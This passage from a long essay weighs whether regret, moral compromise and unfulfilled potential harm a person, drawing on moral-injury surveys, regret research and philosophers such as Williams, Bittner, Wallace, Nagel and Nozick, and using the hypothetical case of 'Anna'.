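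Some moral compromises harm the person who makes them. Litz and Walker summarise research in which people who reported their own transgressions had more guilt, self-blame and intrusive memories than people who reported other kinds of event. People who had been wronged by others had poorer social functioning. In one large study of US veterans, men functioned worst after their own transgressions, and women after betrayals.

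In *Moral injury in animal care workers*, McNally (2026) surveyed 291 people who worked or volunteered in shelters, rescues, veterinary clinics and similar places, where they may have to put animals down. Among those who said they had acted against their own moral code, or failed to act when they should have, 31.8% met the threshold for moral injury, compared with 12.0% of the others. Witnessing wrongdoing, or being directly affected by someone else's, was not significantly linked to meeting the threshold. Participants volunteered for the survey through social media and professional networks, so the percentages may not hold for animal workers in general, but the difference between the groups is what we would expect if people's own acts are especially likely to cause them guilt.

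Betrayal can do lasting damage too. In *NHS healthcare worker experiences of moral injury*, Higginbottom, Stoeck and colleagues (2026) re-interviewed 15 NHS staff in England, first interviewed in 2021. Many now felt betrayed again because they thought the government had neither recognised their sacrifices in the pandemic nor admitted its mistakes. Their distress was about what others had done, so it is not evidence that moral compromise harms the person who makes it.

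### The 2025 survey

For *Moral injury is independently associated with suicidal ideation and suicide attempt*, Griffin, Maguen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,232 people in the United States between July and September 2021. The sample included 401 combat veterans, 431 health workers and 400 first responders, such as police officers, firefighters and paramedics. They came from online panels, mainly one built to represent US households, and the researchers weighted the answers so that each group matched its occupation nationally.

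Participants completed the Moral Injury and Distress Scale (MIDS). They first reported whether they had acted against their own morals, failed to do something they should have done, or seen things that violated their morals. Those who reported any of these then described the event that distressed them most and rated 18 reactions to it over the past month, such as "I feel guilty", each from 0 to 4. The total can reach 72, and a score of 27 or more is a positive screen for probable moral injury.

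Although 924 participants reported an event, the researchers rejected 279 of the descriptions as too vague or not about a moral violation. One rejected answer was "Personal goals that I did not achieve". Troubled Anna might have written something similar about her music, and the researchers would have rejected that too.

About 6.0% of the sample screened positive. Of these, 65.8% had had suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks, compared with 8.8% of everyone else, and 40.5% had attempted suicide at some time, compared with 5.4%. The researchers adjusted for age, gender, race and ethnicity, occupation, and positive screens for depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The table gives the adjusted odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio of 2 means the odds are twice as high among people who screened positive as among similar people who did not.

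| Positive screen | Suicidal thoughts, past two weeks | Suicide attempt, ever |
|---|---|---|
| Moral injury | 3.38 (1.65–6.96) | 6.20 (2.87–13.40) |
| PTSD | 4.76 (2.58–8.77) | 1.94 (0.90–4.20) |
| Depression | 6.17 (3.54–10.77) | 1.19 (0.57–2.46) |

The unadjusted percentages imply an odds ratio of about 20 for suicidal thoughts and about 12 for attempts. Much of the raw association therefore overlaps with depression, PTSD and the other controls, but a good deal remains after adjustment. Of the three conditions, only moral injury had a statistically significant association with past attempts.

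The survey does not show that moral injury makes people six times as likely to attempt suicide, because it took place at one time and compared symptoms from the past month with attempts that might have happened decades earlier. Griffin and colleagues say that an earlier attempt might make someone more likely to screen positive later. Depression may also come before moral injury. *Moral injury in healthcare workers* (Croak, Lamb and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that followed health workers for six months, in which those with a previous diagnosis of depression had higher moral injury scores.

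The adjustments could also err in either direction. Someone who scores just below the threshold for depression counts as not depressed, so some of what looks like moral injury may be milder depression. But if moral injury causes depression, adjusting for depression removes part of moral injury's real effect. The estimates rest on roughly 70 people who screened positive, which is why the confidence intervals are so wide. Some of those 70 had only witnessed something rather than done it, so the odds ratios don't measure moral compromise alone.

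Even so, the survey gives some reason to think that depression and PTSD scales miss part of the distress people feel after moral violations. In the 2026 analysis of the same data, only three of the 33 people with the most severe moral injury symptoms (9.1%) scored in the normal range for both depression and PTSD. The ordinary scales would therefore have detected most severe cases, at least as distress of some kind.

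### How good the measures are

Litz and Walker's review gives reason for caution about these findings. They found no gold-standard measure of moral injury and no agreed rule for deciding who has it. They judged that 14 of the 86 studies they read closely had acceptable internal validity. *Prevalence of occupational moral injury and post-traumatic embitterment disorder*, another review, covers 88 studies. Of these, 77 were cross-sectional, like the 2025 survey, and only 10 had a low risk of bias.

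Litz and Walker think the MIDS covers the aftermath of a person's own transgressions well, which is the part most relevant to Anna. They think it covers witnessing and betrayal poorly, since it has only one item on betrayal by leaders or institutions. They also consider its scores too unstable, because answers given two weeks apart correlated at only 0.68. They prefer the Moral Injury Outcome Scale, which was developed from interviews with service members, veterans and therapists in five countries and has separate scores for shame and violations of trust. However, Litz helped develop that scale, just as some of the survey's authors helped develop the MIDS.

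Mattson, Peteet and Maguen (2026) advise clinicians to record both the event and the symptoms tied to it, and recommend measures that don't overlap with other disorders. They draw on Litz and Walker and on a 2025 systematic review of outcome measures by Griffin, Price and others. Avoiding overlap is difficult. The MIDS, for example, has items about feeling helpless and withdrawing from other people, which would also fit on a depression scale.

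### People who feel nothing

We would still learn nothing about untroubled Anna from better measures of this kind. If she completed the MIDS honestly, she might say that she had once acted against her morals and then answer "not at all" to all 18 reactions, which would give her a score of 0. In the 2025 survey, people who reported no moral violation also scored 0, so a woman who refused to sign would get the same score as Anna.

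She wouldn't be unusual, since 482 of the 645 people with a valid event in the 2026 analysis, about three-quarters, had minimal symptoms. Some had only seen others do wrong, and some had probably made amends or come to see that they were not to blame. Others may have compromised and not minded. A hedonist would say that those people came to no harm, but Socrates would say that some of them were worse off than the people in distress. The scale can't show who is right, because it measures only the distress people report.

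The studies support Hume. Acting against one's conscience seems to leave some people with serious and lasting distress, which is bad for them on almost any theory of well-being. A hedonist can accept this and still say that only the distress was bad for them, not the compromise itself.

### Guilt as a symptom

The more fully troubled Anna recognises what she did, the higher she is likely to score, and a high score suggests that she may need treatment. VanderWeele and colleagues chose items for their proposed questionnaire partly to represent "the emotions that individuals with a healthy conscience experience" after a transgression. So a person's answers could suggest a disorder when her conscience is working properly.

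Some researchers in the field share this worry. Litz and Walker warn against treating ordinary moral struggles as abnormal. VanderWeele and colleagues propose a category of "moral injury disorder" for the most severe cases, but they list dangers including stigma, reliance on drugs instead of counselling, and neglect of the circumstances that caused the injury. Under their definition, a person has the disorder only if her impairment is out of proportion to what would be expected in her culture or religion. They admit that clinicians may not be well placed to judge this.

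In September 2025 the American Psychiatric Association updated the DSM-5-TR, its manual of mental disorders. McNally reports that the update expanded an existing code, Z65.8, into "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem". Z codes are for problems that may need a clinician's attention but are not disorders. In *Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem*, Mattson, VanderWeele and colleagues (2025) say the moral problems covered may include dilemmas, moral distress and moral injury. A doctor can now record that Anna is troubled by what she did without diagnosing an illness.

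That seems a sensible compromise, but much depends on what the doctor does next. Therapists who treat trauma often help patients question inaccurate beliefs, such as a survivor's belief that an assault was her own fault. Mattson, Peteet and Maguen point out that guilt after a moral violation may be an accurate judgement, and trying to correct it too soon can invalidate what the patient is saying. They recommend working out how far the patient was responsible and how far she was constrained, then helping her towards repair and self-forgiveness. Anna's employer pressed her, but she could have refused, so an honest conversation would probably leave her with some guilt.

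A clinical label can also direct attention to the worker and away from the workplace. *Moral injury research at a crossroads* argues that researchers shifted from Shay's concern with relationships and betrayal to a focus on damage inside the individual. One of the health workers Higginbottom and colleagues interviewed made a similar complaint about her managers' offers of support: "all you're doing is bandaging a wound". She wanted them to prevent the injury.

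It therefore matters why a patient's score falls. Anna's might fall because she wrote to the regulator and apologised to the people the report had misled. It might also fall because a therapist persuaded her that signing was not very serious, or because she took a pill that dulled her guilt. The scale could record the same improvement in each case.

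## Whether regret is a harm or a sign of one

A pill that dulled troubled Anna's guilt would probably let her sleep. Whether it would also make her life go better depends on how regret is related to harm, and there are three common views:

- On the pain reading, regret is bad for her because it hurts, much as a headache is.
- On the loss reading, the real harm is whatever she regrets, such as the unwritten music, and her regret is mainly an accurate sign of it.
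- On the fitting reading, regret is the right response to what happened, and it would be worse for her not to feel it.

All three readings could be partly true, since the same regret can hurt, be accurate and be the right thing to feel. They differ on how much better or worse off Anna would be if her regret stopped and nothing else changed. She would clearly be better off on the pain reading, but only a little better off on the loss reading, because she still wouldn't have written any music. She would be worse off in at least one way on the fitting reading.

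### The lorry driver

Bernard Williams believed that regret always involves a thought like "how much better if it had been otherwise". *The 'constitutive thought' of regret* largely accepts this, but adds that the thought must be at least slightly painful, or it is only a judgement, and that the better alternative must be fairly close to what actually happened. Anna can regret turning down a place on a composition course, but it would be fanciful to regret not finding a lost Mozart symphony in the attic. Remorse also involves the thought that one did something wrong or bad. Troubled Anna therefore has remorse about the report but probably only regret about the music, since turning down a course wronged nobody.

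Williams's best-known example is a lorry driver who kills a child who runs into the road. The driver was careful and could not have stopped. Anyone who saw the accident would be horrified, but the driver will feel something more, because he is the one who killed the child. Williams called this agent-regret. Most philosophers think guilt would be out of place, because the driver did nothing wrong, but he can still wish he had taken another route.

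This seems to be a problem for the loss reading. The child lost a life and the parents lost a child, while the driver seems to have lost only his peace of mind. But perhaps it is bad for him to have killed someone. Suppose a child will run out in front of one of two lorries, both driven carefully, and the driver who hits the child will later forget the whole day. Most of us would still rather not be that driver. We might also feel uneasy about wishing it on the other one, which suggests that we see it as a misfortune for whoever hits the child. Our preference not to be that driver can't be merely moral, as it might be with Anna's signature, because he did nothing wrong. A desire theorist can appeal to his strong aversion to killing a child, while a hedonist would have to say that the accident was bad for him only while he remembered it.

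Williams also thought that friends would be right to console the driver, but that we would have doubts about a driver who recovered too easily. Those doubts support the fitting reading, but they are mainly about his character. We need a further argument to show that the calm driver is worse off. *The Normative Justifications of Regret* (Briley, 2019) describes one from Williams, who argued that what we have done, including by accident, is part of who we are, so people who detach themselves from all of it can't keep their identity and character as agents. That may be true of someone who disowned every unintended result of his actions, but it is hard to believe of a man who is calm about one accident.

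The philosopher R. Jay Wallace doubts that agent-regret is a distinct kind of regret. According to Holroyd's *On regretting things I didn't do and couldn't have done*, Wallace thinks the driver's regret is not importantly different from that of the child's parents, since the accident damages things that both care about. He calls both personal regret. But the driver may want to tell the parents how sorry he is for what he did, and they have nothing similar to say to him. Williams's term is useful for marking that difference, even if the two kinds of pain are otherwise alike.

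### Bittner's case against regret

In 1992 the philosopher Rüdiger Bittner argued that it is unreasonable to regret what one has done, because a person who regrets acting badly adds her own misery to the bad thing she has already done. Spinoza had said something similar in his *Ethics* (Part IV, Proposition 54), where he called the person who repents "twice wretched" because he is overcome first by a bad desire and then by sadness.

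The obvious reply is that regret is useful because it makes us notice our mistakes, so we learn from them and do better in future. Bittner thought this reply confused two kinds of people who feel no regret: heartless people, who see nothing wrong in what they did, and reasonable people, who understand that what they did was bad and change their behaviour without being in pain about it.

We could call Bittner's second kind of person reasonable Anna. She knows she shouldn't have signed, writes to the regulator the next morning, never signs anything like it again, and sleeps well. She differs from untroubled Anna, who never thinks about the report. If troubled Anna could become reasonable Anna, her sleepless nights would benefit nobody.

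Briley doubts that reasonable Anna is possible, because attending to a wrong as a wrong may necessarily involve some feeling. This is too strong as a general claim, since most of us can recall a lie we told at school and judge it wrong without a pang. The claim is more convincing about serious wrongs, because we might suspect that a person who felt nothing hadn't fully understood what she had done. Wallace replies similarly to Bittner. He thinks that caring about a friendship, for example, includes being open to pain if one lets it lapse, and that caring without this openness is barely coherent. If so, Anna could avoid the risk of regret only by not caring about honesty, which would be a lot to give up for peace of mind.

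Spinoza himself thought that repentance does more good than harm, because people seldom live by reason. Brady also has actual people in mind in claiming that remorse moves them to make amends more reliably than belief alone. Bittner may be right that a perfectly reasonable person could manage without regret, but it doesn't follow that most of us would behave as well without it.

Bittner also considered the objection that someone who doesn't regret a past act cuts it out of her life. He answered that she can admit the act and say "That is history", meaning that she is no longer in it. *The 'constitutive thought' of regret* asks us to imagine hearing this from someone who had done us a great injury. We would be outraged, and the paper also argues that a person who had really changed would regret the act more. Our outrage shows that the person who injured us owes us something, but his life may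 still be going perfectly well.

Briley discusses Paddy McQueen, who argues that regret is inappropriate when people judge an old choice by values they have acquired since. At thirty-five, Anna may have cared more about a steady income than about music, and chosen accordingly. At sixty, with her mortgage paid off, she may be blaming her younger self for not sharing her current priorities. She could still be right that music would have given her a better life, but she would be wrong to think she chose badly at the time. McQueen's objection applies less to her remorse over the report, because she already thought it was misleading when she signed it.

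### Regrets that our attachments rule out

Wallace distinguishes having some regrets about an event from regretting it all in. All-in regret includes a settled preference, on balance, that the event had not happened. He compares it to a backward-facing intention, because the person has decided what she would do if she had the moment again. Just as it is irrational to intend both to do something and not to do it, it is irrational to regret something all in while affirming it unconditionally.

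Wallace adds that anyone who unconditionally affirms something must also affirm whatever was necessary for it to happen. Suppose Anna kept her job because she signed the report, met her husband at work two years later, and now has a daughter with him. Nothing could make her wish her daughter didn't exist. But her daughter wouldn't exist if Anna hadn't signed, so on Wallace's view Anna can't regret signing, all things considered, even though it may have put strangers in danger.

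Anna might try to regret the signature while affirming that she met her husband, as someone can regret a disaster while admiring the rescuers. According to Holroyd, Wallace allows this only where the event we regret wasn't necessary for the one we affirm. If Anna and her husband would have met anyway through friends, she can regret the signature and still affirm their meeting. If not, she can only have some regrets about the signature.

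Holroyd doubts this account. Wallace suggests that affirmation is an old intention that has persisted, but regret often isn't. A person may deliberately eat an enormous dinner and regret it an hour later. Anna likewise intended to sign, so her regret can't be a leftover intention not to. Holroyd also points out that Wallace applies his rule about necessary causes to affirmation but apparently not to regret. Anna can regret the signature without regretting that she learned to write her name, although she couldn't have signed without it. That seems sensible, but it raises the question of why loving someone should commit us to affirming the necessary causes of their existence.

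Wallace thinks that our attachments lead us to affirm things it would be more appropriate to regret. *Regrettable experiences and the affirmation of life* draws on Nietzsche to argue against this that people can affirm their lives and still do justice to their reasons for regret, because the meaning of a past event depends partly on what they do next. On this view, Anna might affirm a life that includes the signature by devoting part of it to making amends.

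Whichever of them is right, the loss reading needs a qualification. A person may not regret something on balance because she loves what came of it, but she may still have lost something. If Anna had studied composition, she would have had different friends and perhaps a different family, so she may be unable to wish for that life on balance, even if it would have gone better for her.

### A drug that blunts guilt and memory

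Briley mentions the idea of a pill that would erase regretful memories. The nearest real candidate is propranolol, a common heart and blood pressure drug. Psychiatrists have tested whether it can weaken the emotion attached to traumatic memories without erasing the memories, and the results are mixed. It is not an established treatment for remorse. But if a drug like it did work on remorse, who would be better off for taking it?

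The easiest case is a woman who blames herself for an assault that was not her fault. Her regret is painful and inaccurate, and she has nothing to make amends for, so all three readings support giving her the drug. It would be even better if she stopped believing that she was to blame.

The lorry driver's case is nearly as easy if he comes to the doctor a year later, still unable to drive or to sleep through the night. He has visited the parents and answered the inquest's questions, and nothing he does now will help the child. If he had taken the drug on the evening of the accident so that he could go to a football match the next day, we would think much less of him. The fitting reading can explain the difference, because it doesn't imply that he should feel terrible for ever.

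Whether Troubled Anna should take the drug depends mostly on whether she has written to the regulator. If she hasn't, her guilt may be the only thing likely to make her do it. Bittner's reasonable person would take the drug and still write the letter, but a real person may no longer find the letter urgent. The people the report misled would then be worse off, though Anna might not be. If she has already written and apologised, her guilt is less useful and the case for the drug is much stronger.

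Anna could also take the drug at thirty-five, an hour before signing. Critics of memory-blunting drugs worry about cases like this, in which people could do wrong and suffer less for it. They worry mainly about other people's safety, and a hedonist could agree that this use should be illegal but still insist that it would be good for Anna.

If the drug worked completely, it would turn troubled Anna into someone very like untroubled Anna. So anyone who thinks taking it would be bad for her must also think that untroubled Anna is worse off in some respect than troubled Anna. Some people will accept that. Others may find that they object to the drug for moral reasons, or because it would deceive her about her life, and that they don't think she is better off lying awake at night.

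Her regret about the music is different again, because at sixty she could still write some songs, and regret might get her to start. If arthritis or deafness had made that impossible, the regret could no longer lead to any music. A supporter of the loss reading would then have no objection to the drug, provided nobody claimed it had given her back what she lost.

### What people regret

Treating regret as a sign of loss depends on whether the regret is accurate. In the best-known research on this, *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret* (1994), Gilovich and Medvec proposed that people regret their actions more at first, but in the long run regret more what they failed to do.

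Researchers first telephoned 60 adults in Syracuse, New York, and asked whether they had more regret about things they had done or things they hadn't. Three-quarters chose things they hadn't done. In a second survey, 30 adults in the Chicago area first thought of their biggest regret of each kind, and 70% felt more regret about what they had failed to do.

Next they asked 77 people, including retired professors, nursing home residents, students, clerical workers and custodians, to describe their biggest regrets. The answers contained 213 regrets, and only ten were about events outside the person's control. Of the rest, 63% were about failing to act. Eleven were about not pursuing an interest. Nobody regretted time spent on a skill or hobby, even one they had since given up, which is some evidence that Anna wouldn't have regretted the composition course.

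Two further studies used a story about two students. Dave stays at his university and Jim transfers, and both decisions turn out badly. About three-quarters of Cornell students thought Jim would feel more regret at first, but over 60% thought Dave would feel more in the long run. The results were similar when separate groups answered each question.

These studies tested people's beliefs about other people's regret. Only Study 5 compared recent and lifelong regrets that people actually had. The researchers approached 32 adults at bus stops, laundry rooms and similar places in Ithaca, New York, and asked them to recall their most regrettable action and inaction from the past week and from their whole lives. For the past week, 53% regretted the action more, but 84% (27 people) regretted the inaction more when they considered their whole lives. Much of the later writing about regret therefore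 depends on this very small sample.

Yeung and Feldman published a replication in 2022. FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists the replication's outcome as mixed. *Revisiting the temporal pattern of regret in action and inaction* (Yeung, 2021), a thesis version of the same work, reports results from 988 online participants. The table compares effect sizes, where 0 means an even split between action and inaction.

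| What participants did | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Said which kind they regretted more in life | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Judged Dave and Jim, same people, short term | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Judged Dave and Jim, same people, long term | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Judged Dave and Jim, separate groups, short term | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Judged Dave and Jim, separate groups, long term | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Recalled their own regrets, recent | 0.06 | 0.05 |
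| Recalled their own regrets, lifetime | 0.56 | 0.04 |

The original pattern was weaker in three of the four designs. The fourth, Study 5, showed no pattern, and its lifetime effect almost disappeared. Yeung suggests that "action" may mean different things in different designs. Jim acts by changing universities while Dave keeps things as they are, but a person recalling her own life may count anything she did as an action. Anna's refusal of the place on the course could count as action or inaction. People may also be better at repeating a common belief about regret than at comparing two regrets of their own.

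Richardson and Gilovich (2023), in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, reran Study 5 with 2,600 visitors to a Chicago science museum. Each visitor wrote down one regretted action and one regretted inaction, either from the last few days or from their whole life, and then chose the worse one. The action was chosen by 58% of visitors for recent regrets and 51% for lifetime regrets. Inactions therefore mattered more over the longer period, as the theory predicts, but still only 49% of visitors regretted them more than actions. Richardson and Gilovich call this a partial replication. They suggest that many visitors were too young for lifelong regrets to have developed, but this is a guess because they did not report the visitors' ages.

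Regrets of inaction may be more common without being worse. *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets* found that adults reported more lifetime regrets about inaction than about action, but that regrets about actions were slightly more intense. It found no sign that time made regrets of inaction stronger or regrets of action weaker.

Overall, these findings modestly support the loss reading, because people's biggest regrets are mostly about things that would matter on almost any theory of well-being. *What we regret most . . . and why* combined 11 studies that ranked regrets and found education at the top, followed by career, romance and parenting. In *Life satisfaction, regret, and death reflection among older adults in Turkey*, Talu (2026) asked 48 people aged 65 and over what they wished they had not done or wished had not happened. Lost chances of education still came up. Three-quarters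 of the sample had not gone beyond secondary school.

But there are good reasons to doubt that the strength of a regret matches the size of the loss. Gilovich and Medvec suggest that people's fears fade with time, so that they no longer understand why they didn't act. In a study they cite, current Cornell students thought an extra course would disrupt their lives more than graduates, on average three and a half years out of college, thought it would have disrupted theirs. People can also keep imagining more good things that would have happened if they had acted. If Anna's regret has grown since she was thirty-five, though the amount of music she lost has not, it may be because she has forgotten how frightened she was of being poor, and has imagined a second symphony and then a third.

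Regret also depends on opportunity. Experiments in *What we regret most . . . and why* linked stronger regret to areas of life where people saw more opportunity. Anna had an offer. An equally gifted woman whose family could never have paid for lessons might regret the music less, though she lost just as much of it.

### Ideals and duties

Anna's two troubles differ in more than whether she acted or failed to act. She fell short of the person she thought she ought to be when she signed the report, and of the person she would ideally have been when she gave up music. Davidai and Gilovich report six studies of this difference in *The ideal road not taken* (2018). They found that people's most enduring regrets more often came from falling short of their ideal selves than from falling short of the selves they thought they ought to be.

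They explain this partly by how people cope. People are quicker to do something about a failure of duty than about a failure to live up to their hopes, so regrets about ideals are more likely to remain unresolved. There is usually something obvious to do about a failure of duty. Anna can write to the regulator this week, but nobody can tell her what would resolve her regret about the music.

This explanation is consistent with the idea, part of the fitting reading, that regret leads people to put things right, although the same people might have acted from a sense of duty alone. It also makes regret a less reliable way to compare losses. If Anna at sixty regrets the music more than the report, this may only show that she did something about the report. It doesn't show that the unwritten music was worse for her, still less that it mattered more than the danger to other people.

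### Wistful regrets and painful ones

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman disagreed with Gilovich and Medvec about how much long-term regrets hurt. He thought people's old regrets about inaction were largely wistful, more like nostalgia than misery, and so not very troubling. *Varieties of regret* (Gilovich, Medvec and Kahneman, 1998) reports their three joint studies of the emotions involved in regret. Regrets about actions mainly brought "hot" emotions such as anger. Regrets about inaction brought both wistful feelings and despair, so each side was partly right.

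The result matters most for the pain reading. If regret is bad only because it hurts, a wistful Anna has hardly been harmed and might even enjoy the feeling, while a despairing Anna with the same past has been harmed a good deal. On the loss reading, both have lost the same music and differ only in how they feel about it. The studies can't establish which reading is right, but they show that asking whether someone has regrets is a poor way to find out how much she is suffering, since a yes could mean nostalgia or misery.

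### Life regret and well-being

A life regret is a lasting regret about an important part of one's life. *The relationship between life regrets and well-being* (Rutledge, Williams and Barlow, 2024) reviews 31 relevant studies, found by screening about 9,000 records. People with more life regrets, or stronger or more frequent ones, consistently had lower well-being. They tended to be less satisfied with their lives and more depressed, and often reported worse health.

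The studies measured regret in such different ways that Rutledge and colleagues did not calculate an overall effect. Some recorded only whether people had a life regret, while others recorded how many regrets people had, how strong the regrets were or how often they came to mind. Most of the samples that reported ethnicity were largely white, and women made up at least half of the participants in nearly all the studies.

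The direction of the effect is also unclear, because 26 of the studies measured regret and well-being at a single point in time. Depressed people may look back more often and see more to regret. Personality could explain part of the link too. In a study of 111 older Canadians, people with stronger and more frequent regrets were more depressed, but regret no longer predicted depression once the researcher controlled for personality and similar traits. The study was small, and these controls may have removed some of the effect of regret itself, because neuroticism questionnaires ask people how often they feel distressed, which could include distress about their regrets.

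A reliable link between regret and low well-being would not show whether regret is a harm or a sign of one, because both views predict that link. A man who regrets his marriage may be unhappy because he regrets it or because it is a bad marriage. Life satisfaction is an especially awkward measure here because it may record the same judgement as the regret. Someone who thinks her life would have been much better if she had gone to university will probably rate it lower for that reason.

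Two experiments are more informative. In one, researchers prompted Swiss psychology students to feel regret before going to sleep. Only those who habitually had regretful thoughts at bedtime took longer to fall asleep. In the other, a writing exercise made older adults' regrets less intense, which protected them from some of the sleep problems that strong regret otherwise predicted. Neither experiment changed the participants' pasts, so the effects must have come from the regret itself. This is the best evidence for the view that regret is itself a harm, although poor sleep is a fairly small part of how a life goes.

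Other findings suggest that regret is worth having when people can act on it. In a study that followed women for 11 years from their late thirties, those who changed their lives in response to a regret were later in better mental and physical health than those who had a regret and did nothing. The women who managed to change may have had other advantages, though. In a three-year study of retirees, people who worked at undoing a regret when they had a good chance of success were more active and more satisfied with retirement, while those who kept trying when they had little chance became less satisfied. This roughly matches the example of the drug, in which Anna has more reason to keep her regret while she can still act on it.

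In the largest study in the review, of 3,579 Dutch women, those who had fully come to terms with a regret were the most satisfied with their lives, and those who had not were the least satisfied. Coming to terms with a regret is different from never having had one, though Bittner might take the finding as support. A woman can accept that she missed her chance to study and think about it without pain, and her satisfaction may rise as a result, while she still believes just as firmly that her life would have been better if she had gone.

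## Whether unfulfilled potential is a loss when nobody feels it

A woman who has come to terms with missing university may still think her life would have been better if she had gone. Untroubled Anna has no such thought about music. If a friend mentioned the composition course, she would probably need a moment to remember which year it was. Other people may have missed some good music because she gave it up, but if giving it up was a loss to Anna herself, she has never felt it.

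### Losing something without minding

In *Death* (1970), Thomas Nagel describes an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. A carer satisfies his few remaining desires, and he is happy as long as he has a full stomach and a dry nappy. Nagel thinks most of us would consider this a terrible misfortune, mainly for the man himself. Nobody pitied him when he was in the same condition at three months old, but we pity him now because of the person he was and could have been. Nagel concludes that what is good or bad for someone can depend on his hopes and possibilities as well as on what he enjoys and suffers.

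The injured man, though, lost abilities he used every day, and presumably had plans that depended on them. Anna still has her mind, her friends and her plans. She is closer to another of Nagel's examples, a man who cheerfully wastes his life trying to communicate with asparagus plants. Nobody injured him and he never minds, so if his life went badly for him, it must be because of what he did with it. But Anna did nothing so pointless, and she may have done useful work for most of her career. Someone could pity that man and still think that she did well enough.

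Nagel also argues that hedonists explain some losses backwards. Finding out that a friend has betrayed us makes us unhappy, and the natural explanation is that betrayal is bad for us. It would be strange to say that betrayal is bad only because finding out makes us unhappy. Similarly, troubled Anna is unhappy about the music because she thinks giving it up was bad for her. If she is right, it was already bad before she began to mind, so it is bad for untroubled Anna too. But troubled Anna could be wrong, since people can be miserable about things that did them no harm.

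The best-known argument that feelings are not all that matters is Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). He imagines a machine that stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. You choose the experiences beforehand, but in the tank you believe they are really happening. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do things, not just seem to do them. He thought we also want to be a certain sort of person, and there is no answer to whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind. Finally, he thought we want contact with a reality that people didn't make.

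In 1989 he added that we wouldn't want our children to have blissful lives that depended on deceptions they never discovered. He also denied that the machine is bad only because it frustrates our desires, since he thought contact with reality is important whether or not we want it.

If Nozick is right, hedonism is false, because a life can lack something important without feeling any different. But it doesn't follow that Anna's life lacks anything. She does things, she is a definite sort of person, and her friends are real. A list theorist who counted friendship, knowledge and contact with reality as goods, but not the development of one's abilities, could agree with Nozick about the machine and still find nothing missing from Anna's life. *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011) compares Nozick's passage about the machine to a Rorschach test, because readers find such different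 arguments in it.

### Preferences that shrink

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about people much worse off than Anna. Sen pointed out that people who live with lasting deprivation, such as landless labourers or wives whose husbands control them, often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what they can get. Nussbaum described Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India. Only men could train for the better-paid work there, and Jayamma accepted this as the way things were. Her preference was adaptive, meaning that she had come to want less because of her poor circumstances. If we judged her working life by whether she got what she wanted, we might conclude that little was wrong with it.

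Suppose Rosa had the same musical gift as Anna but left school at fourteen to work in a cannery. She has never heard of a composition course, and she is content. Most people would hesitate to say that Rosa lost nothing. If her contentment doesn't show that she lost nothing, it is unclear why Anna's would.

Poverty probably explains why Rosa wants so little, whereas Anna had a good alternative when she made her choice. Anna may still have adapted, because people often lose interest in what they have given up. But losing interest isn't always a reason to doubt what someone now wants. People who wanted to be astronauts at eight, for example, usually lose interest because they grow up.

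Adaptive preferences therefore make contentment weak evidence that a person has everything she needs, but we can't tell from them what she lacks. It is easy to say what Jayamma lacks, because nearly everyone has reason to want fair pay and a chance of promotion. Few people need to write symphonies, so we would need a further reason to think Rosa and Anna both lost something by not writing them.

### What a hedonist can say

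Even hedonists believe in losses that nobody feels, because people don't feel the absence of a pleasure they never had. A hedonist can agree that the injured man, Rosa and Anna each lost something if they would otherwise have had more pleasure. The injured man will never again enjoy a conversation or a joke, and Rosa may have spent forty years tired and bored at work. Anna might not have had any more pleasure as a composer, though, since composers also worry about money and reviews.

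If the injured man's carers could give him as much pleasure as his old life would have, a hedonist would have to say that the injury did him no harm. The philosopher Richard Kraut (2024) discusses a more extreme case, which he calls McTaggart's oyster. The oyster feels no pain and only the mildest pleasure, but lives for thousands of years. If a marvellous human life contained a million units of pleasure and the oyster had one unit a day, the oyster's total would overtake the human's after about 2,740 years. Some hedonists accept that the oyster's life would then be better. John Stuart Mill argued instead that some pleasures are better in kind than others, so no amount of the oyster's pleasure could match the pleasure of reading Shakespeare. If Mill is right, composing might have given Anna pleasures that no number of pleasant weekends could replace. But critics have long objected that whatever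 makes a pleasure "higher" must be something other than how pleasant it is.

Hedonists can also question whether we should trust our reactions to such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this their best response to the experience machine. People who aim directly at pleasure tend to get less of it, because they can't lose themselves in a book or a game. We probably enjoy life more if we believe that reading and friendship are valuable in themselves, so we might have that belief even if hedonism were true. This weakens the evidence against hedonism, but it doesn't show that the belief is false.

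People may also refuse the machine because they prefer to keep whatever life they already have, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine learning that they were already in the machine and could leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% chose to leave when they knew nothing about their real lives, 13% when the real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. Each group had only 24 students, so these figures represent 13, 3 and 12 people. One fewer student chose to leave for the life in Monaco than for an unknown life, although we might expect more to do so.

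The philosopher Dan Weijers changed Nozick's story in stages, and each change made people more favourable to the machine, by 40 percentage points in total. Removing irrelevant worries about the machine raised support by 16 points, and asking about a stranger instead of oneself raised it by another 12. Saying that the stranger had already spent half his life in the machine and half outside it, so that neither was the status quo, added the remaining 12.

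These results suggest that much of the usual resistance to the machine doesn't come from valuing reality. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds that people may be averse to risk, and that some find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. Basil Smith objected that the original groups were too small and that students who left the machine would also lose all their relationships, which isn't quite what Nozick asked people to consider. About half of the students in two of the groups would abandon everything they had known. They may have been curious, but a preference for the status quo can't explain why they would leave.

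If people favour the lives they already have, Anna, who is contented at sixty, is likely to underestimate the life she turned down. Hedonists can't use this bias to dismiss the experience machine objection and also take her word that she missed nothing.

### If Anna had accepted the place

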